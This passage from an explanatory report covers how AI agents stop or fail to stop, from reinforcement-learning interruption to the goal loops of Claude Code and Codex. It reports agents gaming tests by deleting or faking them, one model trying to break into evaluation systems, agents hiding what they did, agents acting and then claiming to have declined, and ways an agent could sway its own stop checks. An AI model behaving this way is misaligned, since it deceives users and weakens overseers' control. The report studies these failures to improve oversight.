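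The explanation lies in how the learner updates its estimates of future reward. After each step, it moves its estimate towards a target. Let e be 1 if the supervisor stopped the agent and 0 otherwise, and let V(s′) be the estimated value of the next state, s′. For a step that ends in a stop, the target is

−e if the stop counts as a terminal state,

−e + γV(s′) if it counts as truncation.

Suppose that γ = 0.99 and V(s′) = 50. Without a stop, the target is 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. If the stop is treated as a truncation, the target falls by the intended penalty of 1, to 48.5. If it is treated as a terminal state, the target falls by 50.5, to −1. Without the penalty, a truncated stop leaves the target unchanged, but a terminal one still lowers it by 49.5. The agent loses all its future reward at a terminal stop, as a walking robot with a survival bonus does when it falls.

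In the experiment, there was no task reward to lose. But RIFT's objective also includes terms for how closely the policy follows the prior and how much it varies its actions. In the exact version of the method, these two terms cancel out for the prior policy, so it loses nothing when an episode ends early. The experiments used an approximation of the prior and let the software adjust the weight on variety, so the terms needn't have cancelled. Since the policy avoided stops, their total was probably positive. A negative total would have given the policy an incentive to seek stops. Treating stops as terminal states can therefore create an unintended incentive, and the designer may not know its direction in advance.

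Truncation removes this effect, and Pronovost and colleagues use it throughout their method. It also fits their theory better, because their proofs assume that the world's dynamics stay fixed, and a terminal state would make the supervisor's behaviour part of those dynamics.

The distinction between a real ending and a cutoff comes from work on time limits. Researchers often cut training episodes off after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can practise from many different starting points. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that programs commonly treated these cutoffs as real endings. That is correct when the task itself lasts for a fixed time, because nothing after the limit matters. In that case, the agent should know how much time is left. A simulated hopping robot with this information learned to throw itself forward at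 the last moment to gain extra distance.

If the time limit is only a convenience for training, the learner should treat the cutoff as truncation. With this correction, a hopping robot trained only on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps. In a small grid with prizes of 50 and 20 and three-step episodes, an agent headed for the larger prize with the correction but always for the nearer one without it. Pardo and colleagues apply the same rule to any early stop that the environment didn't cause, which would include a supervisor pressing a button.

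*Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning that reports termination and truncation as separate signals. It gives the example of a car race that ends after a certain number of laps. The agent should plan for exactly that many laps if the end counts as termination, but drive as though the race will continue if it counts as truncation.

The weakness of truncation is that the learner has to estimate V(s′) without seeing what would have happened next. If a supervisor always stops a robot at the edge of a cliff, the robot never experiences the fall, and its estimate for the edge may be much too high. It may then accept a stop as a small penalty. In the example above, it would do so for any shortcut worth more than 1.

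### The passenger who ends the ride

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, want the agent to avoid being stopped. They have in mind a passenger who ends a ride in a self-driving car because it is uncomfortable, or a user who leaves a recommendation service. In their model, an observer keeps a running total C of the agent's annoying actions, and the agent can't see it. The chance that the observer stops the agent at a given step is

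1 / (1 + exp(b − C)),

where b describes the observer's patience. With b = 5 and a cost of 1 per annoyance, the chance is 0.7% at the start, 12% after three annoyances and 50% after five. After a stop, the agent gets no reward for the rest of the episode.

The agent estimates the hidden costs from the stops and from every step without one. It then discounts future rewards by the estimated chance that it will still be running to collect them. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game on an endless five-lane road, where the agent earned reward by overtaking other cars. The simulated passenger disliked the car picking up coins, but the agent wasn't told this. The new method earned an average reward of 8.7. A standard learner earned 5.3, or 5.9 with a fixed penalty for each stop.

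In a second test, five people watched recorded driving and marked a total of 512 points where they would have ended the ride. A model trained on these stops then took the passenger's place. The new method earned 8.3, compared with 4.9 for the standard learner and 7.4 with the fixed penalty. A version that also penalized the estimated costs at every step earned the most, 11.8.

Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximizing reward are "aligned", because an agent that runs for longer can collect more reward. This is true in their game because the road never ends, so the agent has no finish to delay, and it earns nothing by idling. It can only change lanes, so it can keep the passenger on board only by driving in a way the passenger likes.

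An agent with more options could keep the ride going by other means, such as locking the doors or blocking the passenger's view of the road. The model doesn't treat such actions separately, so if they make a stop less likely, the learner will give them a low cost, just as it does for considerate driving. The paper does warn that an agent may learn people's preferences wrongly, and that people may mislead it on purpose.

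### Which stops should an agent avoid?

An agent should learn to avoid a stop when the stop marks a safety limit. If a supervisor halts a factory robot whenever its arm swings too close to a worker, the robot should learn to keep its distance. A heavy penalty may be appropriate, even the loss of all future reward, because the robot will keep taking the risk if the penalty is small. But the robot also needs an incentive to finish its work, from a task reward or a good prior policy, or it may learn to keep its arm still. It must also have no way to influence the supervisor or the button, or it may learn to prevent the stop without becoming any safer.

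Other stops have nothing to do with the agent's conduct. An operator may be closing for the night, or may have doubts about the robot that are hard to put into words. The agent should then have no incentive to seek or avoid the stop, which is the aim of research on safe interruptibility. These stops are better treated as truncations, and they must carry no penalty. RIFT uses truncation but also applies a penalty of 1 for each stop, so its agents learn to avoid stops, as intended.

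What an agent learns also depends on its learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what happens when a supervisor overrides an agent's actions. Some common algorithms ignored the overrides, while others learned to avoid those that lowered their reward.

In practice, operators often use the same button to stop a robot that is doing something wrong and to switch it off for unrelated reasons. If the learner penalizes every press, a robot that is switched off each evening may learn to avoid whatever it was doing around closing time, or even to avoid the operator. Designers can provide two buttons, or ask the operator to record the reason for each stop, and penalize only the stops that were the robot's fault. This takes extra effort, and an operator in an emergency may well press the wrong button.

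## How does an agent destroy the conditions for finishing its own task?

An agent can make its own task impossible to finish even when it has nothing to gain by carrying on. Usually it takes an ordinary action, such as deleting a file or closing a window, without working out what the rest of the task depends on. Changing the reward for delay doesn't help in these cases, because the agent wasn't trying to delay.

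*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models play video games from the 1990s. The models saw the screen of an emulator, a program that imitates an old computer or console, and chose which keys to press. Quitting a game took several steps, but a model that did so had no way to restart the game and so could not finish it. The researchers therefore ended any run in which the model quit the emulator or left the game locked. Their instructions may have made quitting more likely, because for the DOS games they gave Alt+F4, the usual Windows shortcut for closing a program, as an example of a key combination.

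A model that has quit the emulator is in a dead end because none of its remaining actions affects the game, whereas Murphy's program could still unpause Tetris.

### Missing tests and lost logins

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave seven models system administration tasks on a Linux machine. Each run had ten tasks of up to 25 turns each, and the models saw the results of automated tests as they worked. GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns failing to configure a server for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and then deleted the test script.

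If the program that runs the tests counts a missing script as a failure and the agent can't rewrite the script, the result is a dead end. If the program only counts failed tests, the result is empty satisfaction. Azarm and colleagues classify the deletion as specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task but not its purpose. But an agent that deleted the script while tidying up would leave the machine in the same state.

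This also happens in everyday use. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose coding assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug that the tests had found. The developer could recover the file in seconds if it was saved in Git, but if the assistant deleted the only copy, someone would have to rewrite the tests.

An agent can also lock itself out of the machine it is working on. One SysAdmin task is to make a server accept logins only by cryptographic key. If an agent did this on a remote machine that it logs into with a password, it would be unable to log in again, though someone at the machine could fix the setting in a minute.

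### Repeating, faking and giving up

An agent that can no longer finish its task often has no direct sign of this. It sees another failed test or error message, much as it would if it were one correction away from success.

Some agents get stuck repeating the same actions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' games, the way out of the first room is a door at the bottom of the screen. All the models identified the door, then kept pressing "down" wherever their character was standing. In another game, GPT-4o overwrote its notes on where it had been, then walked back and forth between the same areas. The level could still be finished, but GPT-4o had erased the information it needed to finish it. These models date from 2025 or earlier and barely got past the start of any game, so their results are a poor guide to how often current models get stuck.

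Other agents fake success. When GPT-5 mini couldn't build the database program SQLite in the SysAdmin study, it read the tests and wrote a small script that output the answers the tests checked for. GPT-5.2 failed at a similar task and wrote its own test file.

Zhong and colleagues measured this with tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They took problems from two existing coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, so a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the other, they kept the original test and added the false one, so the same function had to return both 4 and 5. The instructions told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

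On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the first version and 54% of the second. A model can pass even contradictory tests by editing them, by returning an object that compares equal to everything, or by counting calls to the function and returning 4 on the first call and 5 on the second.

Whether such a task is a dead end therefore depends on the terminal set. V(s) is high if the set contains every state in which the tests report success, but zero from the start if it contains only states in which a correct program passes the tests. An agent that aims for the larger set has no reason to report that the task is impossible.

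Models cheated less when they had another way to finish. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some products now include an "impossible" or "blocked" verdict that can serve the same purpose. Stricter instructions also reduced cheating. On a set of shorter programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop if the tests were wrong.

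An agent can also give up too early. In the SysAdmin study, Grok 4 Fast tried a hard task for four or five turns and then moved on. It never opened the test files, and Azarm and colleagues judged all its completed tasks honest. But it completed at most 43% of the tasks, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2, so it presumably abandoned some that it could have finished.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time in its tests of hacking skills. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined area. Attempts to cheat were not consistently more or less common among more capable models, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a good deal.

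A configuration error made one of these tasks impossible. The model working on it wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service, and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. If the model had stopped and reported the error instead, it would not have set off the alert.

An agent's own account of how it finished is weak evidence. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, which tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to hide what it had done. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

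### Acting first and declining afterwards

An agent can also report a problem honestly but too late. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task is nearly identical, but one change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, means the agent should refuse or ask a question. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

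In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent acted and then told the user it had declined. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention and regard it as the most dangerous kind of failure because it falsely reassures the user. Some models did it more often than others, with GPT-5.1 doing it in about 10% of the runs that involved changing something.

When a user asked them to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, some models cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and then told the user they couldn't rebook. The request was impossible from the start, but cancelling took away the user's fallback, which was the seat they already had. The models could have avoided this by looking for the new seat first.

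Lack of information explains only some of these failures. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, the agent had already received the warning sign in 74% of failures. The models also weren't noticeably more careful with tasks that changed something, holding back correctly in 58.5% of those and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have questioned, and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

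### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

If an agent doesn't distinguish between actions it can undo and those it can't, a program around it could do so. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides actions into four classes. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, changes nothing outside the agent. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no inverse, but a further action, such as sending a correction to an email, can make the result acceptable. An irreversible action has no practical remedy.

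By this definition, an action is reversible if an inverse exists, no matter who can carry it out. Suppose an agent removes its own account from the list of administrators. Only an administrator can put the account back, and the agent no longer is one. The action is reversible in principle but leaves the agent in a dead end.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, close this gap by asking what the agent can restore with its existing authority and no help from another person. Their scheme has five classes:

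| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | A saved copy that the agent can write back, before any outsider sees the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
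| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without authorization |

Changes to logins and access rights belong in R3, so an agent would have to ask before removing its own account.

The right class is often hard to determine. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 software tools that agents use. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, the new labels matched the drafts in only 75 cases, and most of the others were stricter.

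Undo commands can also fail to restore the earlier state. In one test, a colleague saved a new version of code after the agent had saved its own. The standard command for undoing the latest version then removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In another test, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text from a formatted editor.

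Classifying actions one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. An agent can safely delete a file or its backup while the other still exists, but if it deletes both, it loses the data.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to search for a way to undo each proposed action before the agent takes it. The program relies on a handwritten catalogue of which actions undo which others. It scores each undo step from 0 to 1 and blocks the action if the lowest score in the sequence is below 0.80.

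The program checks the undo steps against the current state and doesn't simulate the state after the action. An action that removes the permission needed to undo it could therefore pass, since the agent still has that permission during the check. Whoever writes the catalogue would have to anticipate such cases.

Blocking irreversible actions can itself make a task impossible to finish, because customers sometimes ask for something irreversible. In simulated customer service for an airline, POLAR raised the average task scores of four of six models by 0.11 to 0.18. Across three kinds of customer service, though, scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and service. In retail, the open model gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

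### Penalties for losing options

Relative reachability replaces the fixed classes with a number. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable a state y is from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all its policies. If the agent never gets there, γ^N counts as zero. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. As γ approaches 1, R approaches the highest probability of ever reaching y, which is V(x) with y as the only terminal state.

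The penalty compares the agent's state with the one that would have resulted if it had done nothing. For each possible state, it measures how much less reachable that state has become, counting any increase in reachability as zero, and averages the results over all states.

Take an agent with a data file that it needs, a scratch file that it doesn't, and a login. Each is either present or gone, which makes eight states. The agent can delete either file while it has the login, and it can give up the login, but it can't restore anything. At the start, it can reach all eight states. With γ = 1, the penalties are as follows:

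| Action | States still reachable | Penalty | V(s) for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the scratch file | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Delete the data file | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Give up the login | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 |

The penalty depends on what the agent itself can still do, so it is largest for losing the login. A way to undo the action doesn't reduce the penalty if only an administrator can use it. But the penalty is the same for both files, even though the task depends on only one of them.

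A penalty based on the fall in V(s) would distinguish between the two files, but it would still let the agent delete anything its task didn't need, including other people's work. Relative reachability protects more, but it also discourages harmless tidying. Neither is easy to calculate for a real computer, which has far too many possible states to list.

### Planning when every route is risky

An agent in a dead end can never reach its goal, but each step still adds to its cost, so its total cost is infinite. Even a tiny chance of a dead end therefore makes a policy's expected cost infinite. In some tasks, every policy carries such a chance, so they all have the same infinite expected cost and the agent can't choose between them by minimizing it.

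Kolobov and colleagues propose two ways to handle dead ends. The first is to assign a finite penalty D to ending up in one. Their example is a traveller who might miss a concert because of a tight flight connection, and would lose only the price of the ticket. The second is to find the policies with the highest chance of reaching the goal, then choose the one among them with the lowest expected cost when it succeeds. They suggest this for climbing Mount Everest, where a dead end means somebody dies.

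A finite penalty D for dead ends can make an agent better off in a dead end than trying to reach the goal. Suppose D is 100, and the agent's only useful action costs 1.01 and has a 1% chance of reaching the goal, but otherwise leads to a dead end. Trying has an expected cost of 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, so the agent would do better to make the goal unreachable if it could do so at no cost. Raising D doesn't help if the cost of the action rises in proportion. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up at any point and take the penalty D, so that no state has an expected cost above D.

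Now suppose an agent has to move a company's only copy of a database to a new server. It can move the data directly, which takes 1 hour and has a 10% chance of destroying it. Or it can make and test a backup first, which takes 5 hours in all and reduces the risk to 1%. Measured in hours, the expected costs are

direct: 1 + 0.1D

careful: 5 + 0.01D.

| Penalty D | Give up | Direct | Careful | Best choice |
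|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 5.01 | Give up |
| 20 | 20 | 3 | 5.2 | Direct |
| 100 | 100 | 11 | 6 | Careful |

The two routes have the same expected cost when D is about 44, although one is ten times as likely to destroy the data. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, where D = 4, a route that costs 1 and fails half the time has the same expected cost as one that costs 3 and always succeeds.

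An agent that puts the chance of success first takes the careful route whatever the value of D, but it would also accept absurd delays for tiny gains. If a third route took 500 hours and reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the agent would choose it. An agent with a finite penalty would choose it only if D were above 495,000 hours.

Kolobov and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same policies once the penalty D is large enough. They know of no principled way to find a large enough value in advance, but a guess of 500 worked on all 21 of their test problems. Solving the problems with a finite penalty was also at least ten times as fast.

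Under the finite penalty, giving up and destroying the data are equally bad, since both incur D. The company would surely prefer an agent that gave up before touching anything. A designer can add a separate penalty for destroying the data. With D = 20 and an extra penalty of 100 hours, the direct route has an expected cost of 13 and the careful one 6.2, so the agent makes the backup.

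## How do coding agents decide that they are done or cannot finish?

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that calls it in a loop. On each call, the program sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. The program then carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, the loop ends when the task is complete or the user cancels it.

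The model usually decides when the task is complete. It stops making tool calls and writes a closing message (OpenAI gives the example "I added the architecture.md you asked for"), which returns control to the user. The whole exchange, from the user's message to the agent's reply, is called a turn. The model generates the closing message itself, just as it generates the end token in an answer, so it can end the turn before the task is complete.

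Long jobs often need many turns. Instead of starting each turn by hand, some developers used a "Ralph loop", a script that repeatedly gives an agent the same prompt. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI built its own version into Codex in April 2026. The user types /goal and a condition, and if a turn ends before the condition is true, Codex starts another. Claude Code's /goal command, described earlier, uses a second model to check whether the condition is true, while in Codex the model that did the work checks it.

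Some loops have no fixed termination criterion. Claude Code's /loop command repeats a prompt at intervals until the user stops it or, according to Anthropic, Claude decides the work is done. One example loop in Anthropic's *Loop engineering* checks every five minutes for new code reviews and failed tests. The loop runs on the user's computer, so switching the computer off ends it. This no longer works if the user moves the loop to the cloud.

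### Claude Code: a second model reads the conversation

In Claude Code, the condition also serves as the agent's first instruction. The checking model gives a short reason with each verdict. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent uses that reason to guide its next turn. If the verdict is "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. If the verdict is "impossible", meaning the checking model thinks the condition can never become true, Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed.

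A fresh model, rather than the one doing the work, decides whether the condition is met, which Anthropic presents as an advantage. But the checking model can't run commands or open files, so it can use only what the agent has shown. "All tests in test/auth pass" works as a condition because the agent runs the tests and the output appears in the conversation. Anthropic advises users to also state how to check the condition, for example that "npm test" should exit with code 0, which signals success.

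Users who want an independent measurement can write a Stop hook, which Claude Code runs whenever the agent finishes a turn. The hook can be a script that runs the tests itself. It takes more work to set up and applies to every session in its scope, not just to one job.

To limit how long a goal runs, Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". The agent reports its own progress against this clause, and the checking model judges from the conversation whether it has been met. Claude Code counts the turns it has evaluated and shows the count to a user who types /goal, but Anthropic doesn't list that count among the checking model's inputs. If the agent miscounts or stops mentioning the number, the goal may run past 20 turns.

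Resuming a session makes the count even less certain. Claude Code restores an unfinished goal but resets the turn count, the timer and the baseline for counting tokens. Suppose a user closes a session after 15 turns and resumes it the next day. The status display restarts from zero, but the agent's old progress reports are still in the conversation. Anthropic doesn't say whether the next turn counts as turn 16 or turn 1. If it counts as turn 1, the goal never reaches its limit as long as the user keeps closing the session after 15 turns.

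An agent can also suspend the check accidentally. Claude Code postpones the evaluation whenever the agent ends a turn with a command still running in the background. If the agent runs the tests in the background and they hang, the checking model can't return a verdict or apply the 20-turn clause until something stops the tests.

Claude Code handles this with check-ins. Once background work has held up the goal for 30 minutes, the program prompts the agent to look at the running tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck. If the session is idle, the program starts a turn to do this. By default, the second check-in comes an hour after the first, and the third two hours after that. After three idle check-ins, the program starts no more until the user sends a prompt. Earlier versions had no such cap, so a hung process could keep triggering turns all night. In a non-interactive session, such as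 one started by a script, check-ins come only at the end of a turn. A hung process could apparently keep such a session waiting indefinitely, though an idle session costs little.

Claude Code also ends the loop for lack of progress if the agent answers the checking model for several turns in a row without using any tools. It prints a warning and returns control to the user. The goal stays set, and evaluation resumes after the user's next prompt. This rule doesn't stop an agent that runs the same failing test over and over, because running a test counts as using a tool.

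Errors can end the loop too. Claude Code clears the goal after a login failure, when the account's credit runs out, when the model is unavailable, or when the conversation is too long even after automatic summarizing. If a server is overloaded, it retries three times and then pauses the goal. It also pauses the goal when the account reaches a usage limit. If the user has set no other limit, the usage limit may be the first stop that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

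### Codex: the agent checks its own work

Codex stores each goal in a local database. An article on CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers, reproduces the instructions and tool definitions that OpenAI's code gives the model. Two blog posts, 60ke's *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析* and luna-shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)*, cover the same code and describe the same division of powers. All three date from May or June 2026. Codex had reached version 0.170.0 by 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so some details may have changed.

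The model can read the goal, create one if the user explicitly asks for it, and set its status to "complete" or "blocked". Only the user or the program can pause or resume a goal, or mark it as having run out of budget or usage allowance. The user can also edit or clear it. The model can't create a new goal while one exists, so it has no tool for replacing a hard goal with an easier one.

OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* limits goals to 4,000 characters and recommends putting longer instructions in a file that the goal refers to. If the agent can edit that file, it has another way to change its own termination criterion.

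OpenAI's guide to goals says the model may start a goal and mark it complete, but doesn't mention a "blocked" status. It asks users to say in the goal what the agent should do if it gets stuck. OpenAI seems to have added the "blocked" status later.

When a turn ends with the goal still active, Codex starts the next one with a hidden message that repeats the goal and explains how to check it. The model should treat completion as unproven, list every requirement, and look for evidence in the current files and test results. It should count a passing test as evidence only after confirming that the test covers the requirement. This check has to "prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work". If the evidence is weak, the model should keep working.

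These instructions are demanding, but the model that applies them is the one that did the work. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says that Codex stops "when it's confident it has reached the stopping condition", which describes the mechanism more closely than the claim in OpenAI's guide that the evidence decides whether a goal is done. *Follow a goal* also tells users to think of a goal as a task they don't need to monitor, which seems optimistic given how often models in the experiments above cheated on tests.

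Luna-shi objects to describing a Codex goal as a loop that runs until the model says it is done, and points to the conditions for starting another turn. The session must be idle with no user message waiting, and the goal must be active and within its budget. Codex also won't continue in plan mode, where the agent only makes proposals. These conditions prevent some unwanted turns, but none of them tests whether a goal the model marked complete was actually complete.

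A goal counts as "blocked" only when the same obstacle has recurred in at least three consecutive turns, counting the one the user started, and the agent can't make progress without the user's help or a change in the outside world. Work that is just hard, slow or uncertain doesn't qualify. If the user resumes a blocked goal, the count starts again.

The three-turn rule should discourage early quitting of the kind seen in Grok 4 Fast, but it has a drawback when the task really is impossible. GPT-5 cheated far less when it could hand an impossible task to a person, and the rule delays that option while the agent is still instructed to make progress.

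The model apparently has to count blocked turns itself. The stored record, as 60ke reproduces it, contains the goal, its status, the budget and the tokens and time used, but no such count. The model would have to work it out from the conversation, which Codex summarizes when it grows too long. 60ke also shows a program that rejects the first two attempts to declare a goal blocked, but it is the blogger's simulation, not OpenAI's code.

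A user can also set a token budget, for example 200,000 tokens. Codex itself counts the model's output tokens and any uncached input tokens. When the total reaches the budget, Codex marks the goal as budget-limited, not complete, and starts no further turns. It may also tell the model to wrap up the current turn, but a turn can include many actions, so the work ends soon only if the model follows that instruction.

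OpenAI describes a further safeguard against idle loops, in which Codex doesn't start another automatic turn if the last one made no tool call. According to the CSDN article, this intention appears in a code comment, but there is no obvious separate setting that implements it.

In *Codex fail into looping for whole night with a goal*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the agent kept asking for a minor authorization from 3 a.m. to 9 a.m. At four or five messages a minute, it would have sent roughly 1,400 to 1,800 messages, and they used up the allowance of a $200 plan. The rule about tool calls should have stopped this almost at once, and so should the "blocked" rule if that version had it. Perhaps the agent made a trivial tool call each time. This single complaint shows that an agent can keep running after it has identified what is blocking it, but not how common the problem is.

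Closing the app may not reliably stop the agent either. According to Releasebot, the Codex app began on 10 November to resume recent local chats automatically after a quit or a crash. OpenAI's guide says that interruptions pause a goal, so it is unclear whether a goal interrupted by a crash stays paused or resumes with the chat. Pausing or clearing the goal before closing the app is safer.

### Who controls each exit

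The table shows who or what carries out each step in stopping. "Agent" means the model doing the work, and "program" means Claude Code or Codex itself.

| Exit | Measures | Decides | Enforces | Can the agent influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: "met" | Agent | Checking model | Program | Yes, it supplies the evidence |
| Claude Code: "impossible" | Agent | Checking model | Program | Yes, it supplies the evidence |
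| Claude Code: "stop after 20 turns" | Agent | Checking model | Program | Yes, through its progress reports |
| Claude Code: several turns without tools | Program | Program | Program | Yes, any tool call prevents it |
| Claude Code: cap on idle check-ins | Program | Program | Program | Yes, by managing its background work |
| Claude Code: error or usage limit | Program and model provider | Program | Program and model provider | Partly, for example by how fast it uses credit |
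| Codex: "complete" | Agent | Agent | Program | Yes |
| Codex: "blocked" | Agent | Agent | Program | Yes |
| Codex: token budget | Program | Program | Program, but the agent ends the current turn | Partly, by how fast it uses tokens and how soon it wraps up |
| Codex: automatic turn without tools | Program | Program | Program | Yes, any tool call prevents it |
| Codex: usage limit | OpenAI | OpenAI | Program and OpenAI | Partly, by how fast it uses the allowance |
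| Either: user clears or interrupts the goal | User | User | Program | Yes, through what it tells the user |

The cap on check-ins and the two rules about tools stop the loop but leave the goal in place, so the user's next message can start the agent again.

An agent can delay the end of its token budget by using tokens slowly, but it will still run out if it keeps working. It could, however, go on forever without reaching "complete" or "blocked" by never choosing either. The table also assumes that the agent can't tamper with the program. Codex runs local sessions in a sandbox that restricts changes outside the project folder, which should normally protect the database holding the goal. If a user lifts those restrictions, the agent might be able to change the record of its budget.

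### One goal, four histories

Suppose a folder contains 40 tests, three of which fail, and the user sets the goal "all tests in this folder pass" with no turn limit or budget.

If all goes well, the agent fixes the three bugs and runs the tests, and the output reads "40 passed". In Claude Code, the checking model then returns "met". In Codex, the agent goes through its audit and marks the goal complete.

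If the agent changes another file after its last test run, the old output stays in the conversation, and the checking model can't rerun the tests. Anthropic doesn't say how the checking model should treat old results. Codex instructs the agent to inspect the current state, but nothing forces it to. The problem is easier to correct when the agent fixes the bugs but doesn't show the test output. The checking model should then return "not yet met" and give the missing result as its reason, so the agent runs the tests in the next turn.

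Suppose the agent deletes the three failing tests, and the output reads "37 passed". This is empty satisfaction, although "all tests" in the goal could mean the 40 at the start or the 37 at the end. In Claude Code, the checking model may well judge the goal met. It could object if the conversation shows the deletion, but if the agent deleted the tests by running a cleanup script, the conversation may show only the script's name. Codex tells the agent to preserve the goal's original scope, so an agent that deletes tests and marks the goal complete is breaking its instructions, but no second model reviews that decision.

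A more precise goal helps. Anthropic recommends adding constraints such as "no other test file is modified". The security company Trail of Bits adds constraints by trial and error, excluding each new shortcut its staff find from the next version of the prompt (*How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*, 2026). This works for a prompt that a team reuses, but a user who runs a goal once learns about the shortcut too late.

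In the third history, the agent tidies up and deletes the only copy of a database file that every test reads, which leaves it in a dead end. Every test run produces an error, and neither program's rule about tools applies, because the agent keeps running commands to repair the damage. Claude Code continues until the checking model returns "impossible", the account reaches a limit or the user steps in. Anthropic doesn't say how much evidence an "impossible" verdict requires or whose help counts. If a colleague has a backup, the condition can still come true, so a checking model that applied "never" literally would return "not yet met" each time.

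Codex's definition of "blocked" suits this case better, because it covers obstacles that only the user or an outside change can remove. In terms of the formal test, a goal is blocked if V(s) is zero when only the agent's own actions count. If the missing file is the obstacle for three turns, the agent should declare the goal blocked, and the user can restore the file and resume. But OpenAI doesn't define when two obstacles are the same. If each attempted repair produces a different error message, the agent may treat each one as a new obstacle and never reach three turns with the same one.

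Some impossible goals produce no error message. In one of Trail of Bits' examples, the agent is told to find exactly one unreported critical vulnerability that lets a remote attacker run code in widely used software. If there isn't one, the goal can't succeed, but the agent can't tell this apart from not having searched long enough. Under Codex's rules, difficulty and uncertainty aren't grounds for "blocked", so an agent that followed the rules strictly might search until its allowance ran out.

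In the fourth history, three tests still fail, but the agent writes that all 40 pass. In Codex, if the agent also marks the goal complete, the loop ends. Claude Code's checking model may catch the false report because no test output supports it, and is more likely to if the goal names a command and an exit code. But the agent might write a small script that prints "40 passed", just as GPT-5 mini wrote one that printed the expected answers for a database program. Such output can look exactly like that of a real test run. Neither company's guide gives an error rate for these verdicts, so users can't tell how often a false report is accepted.

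A Stop hook that runs the original test command would expose the false report if the agent can't edit the hook or the test program. If the agent deleted tests, the hook would still accept the 37 that remained, unless its script also compared the folder with a saved copy.

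## Do agents stop when told to before the task is finished?

An operator may want to stop an agent long before it meets its termination criterion, perhaps because nobody needs the result any more. The operator can tell the agent to stop, which works only if the agent complies, or end the process it runs in. On Linux, a program can ignore SIGTERM, the signal for requesting that it exit, but SIGKILL makes the operating system end the program immediately. If the agent is a language model called in a loop, ending the program that runs the loop also stops the agent.

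Asking an agent to stop, rather than killing it, lets it leave its work in order. An operator who kills an agent halfway through moving a database may find half the records on each server.

*Human Control* (2023) models a request to stop as a sequence of events. The AI system makes some early decisions, a person may or may not ask it to shut down, the system decides whether to obey, and it then shuts down or keeps running. Obeying and shutting down are separate events, and the system counts as shut down only if any agents it has started have shut down too.

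When a stop is imposed, the agent doesn't decide whether to obey. Its earlier decisions can still affect whether a person asks for a stop or whether the kill signal reaches its target. An agent that would obey every request can therefore still be hard to stop.

### Why an agent might prevent the stop

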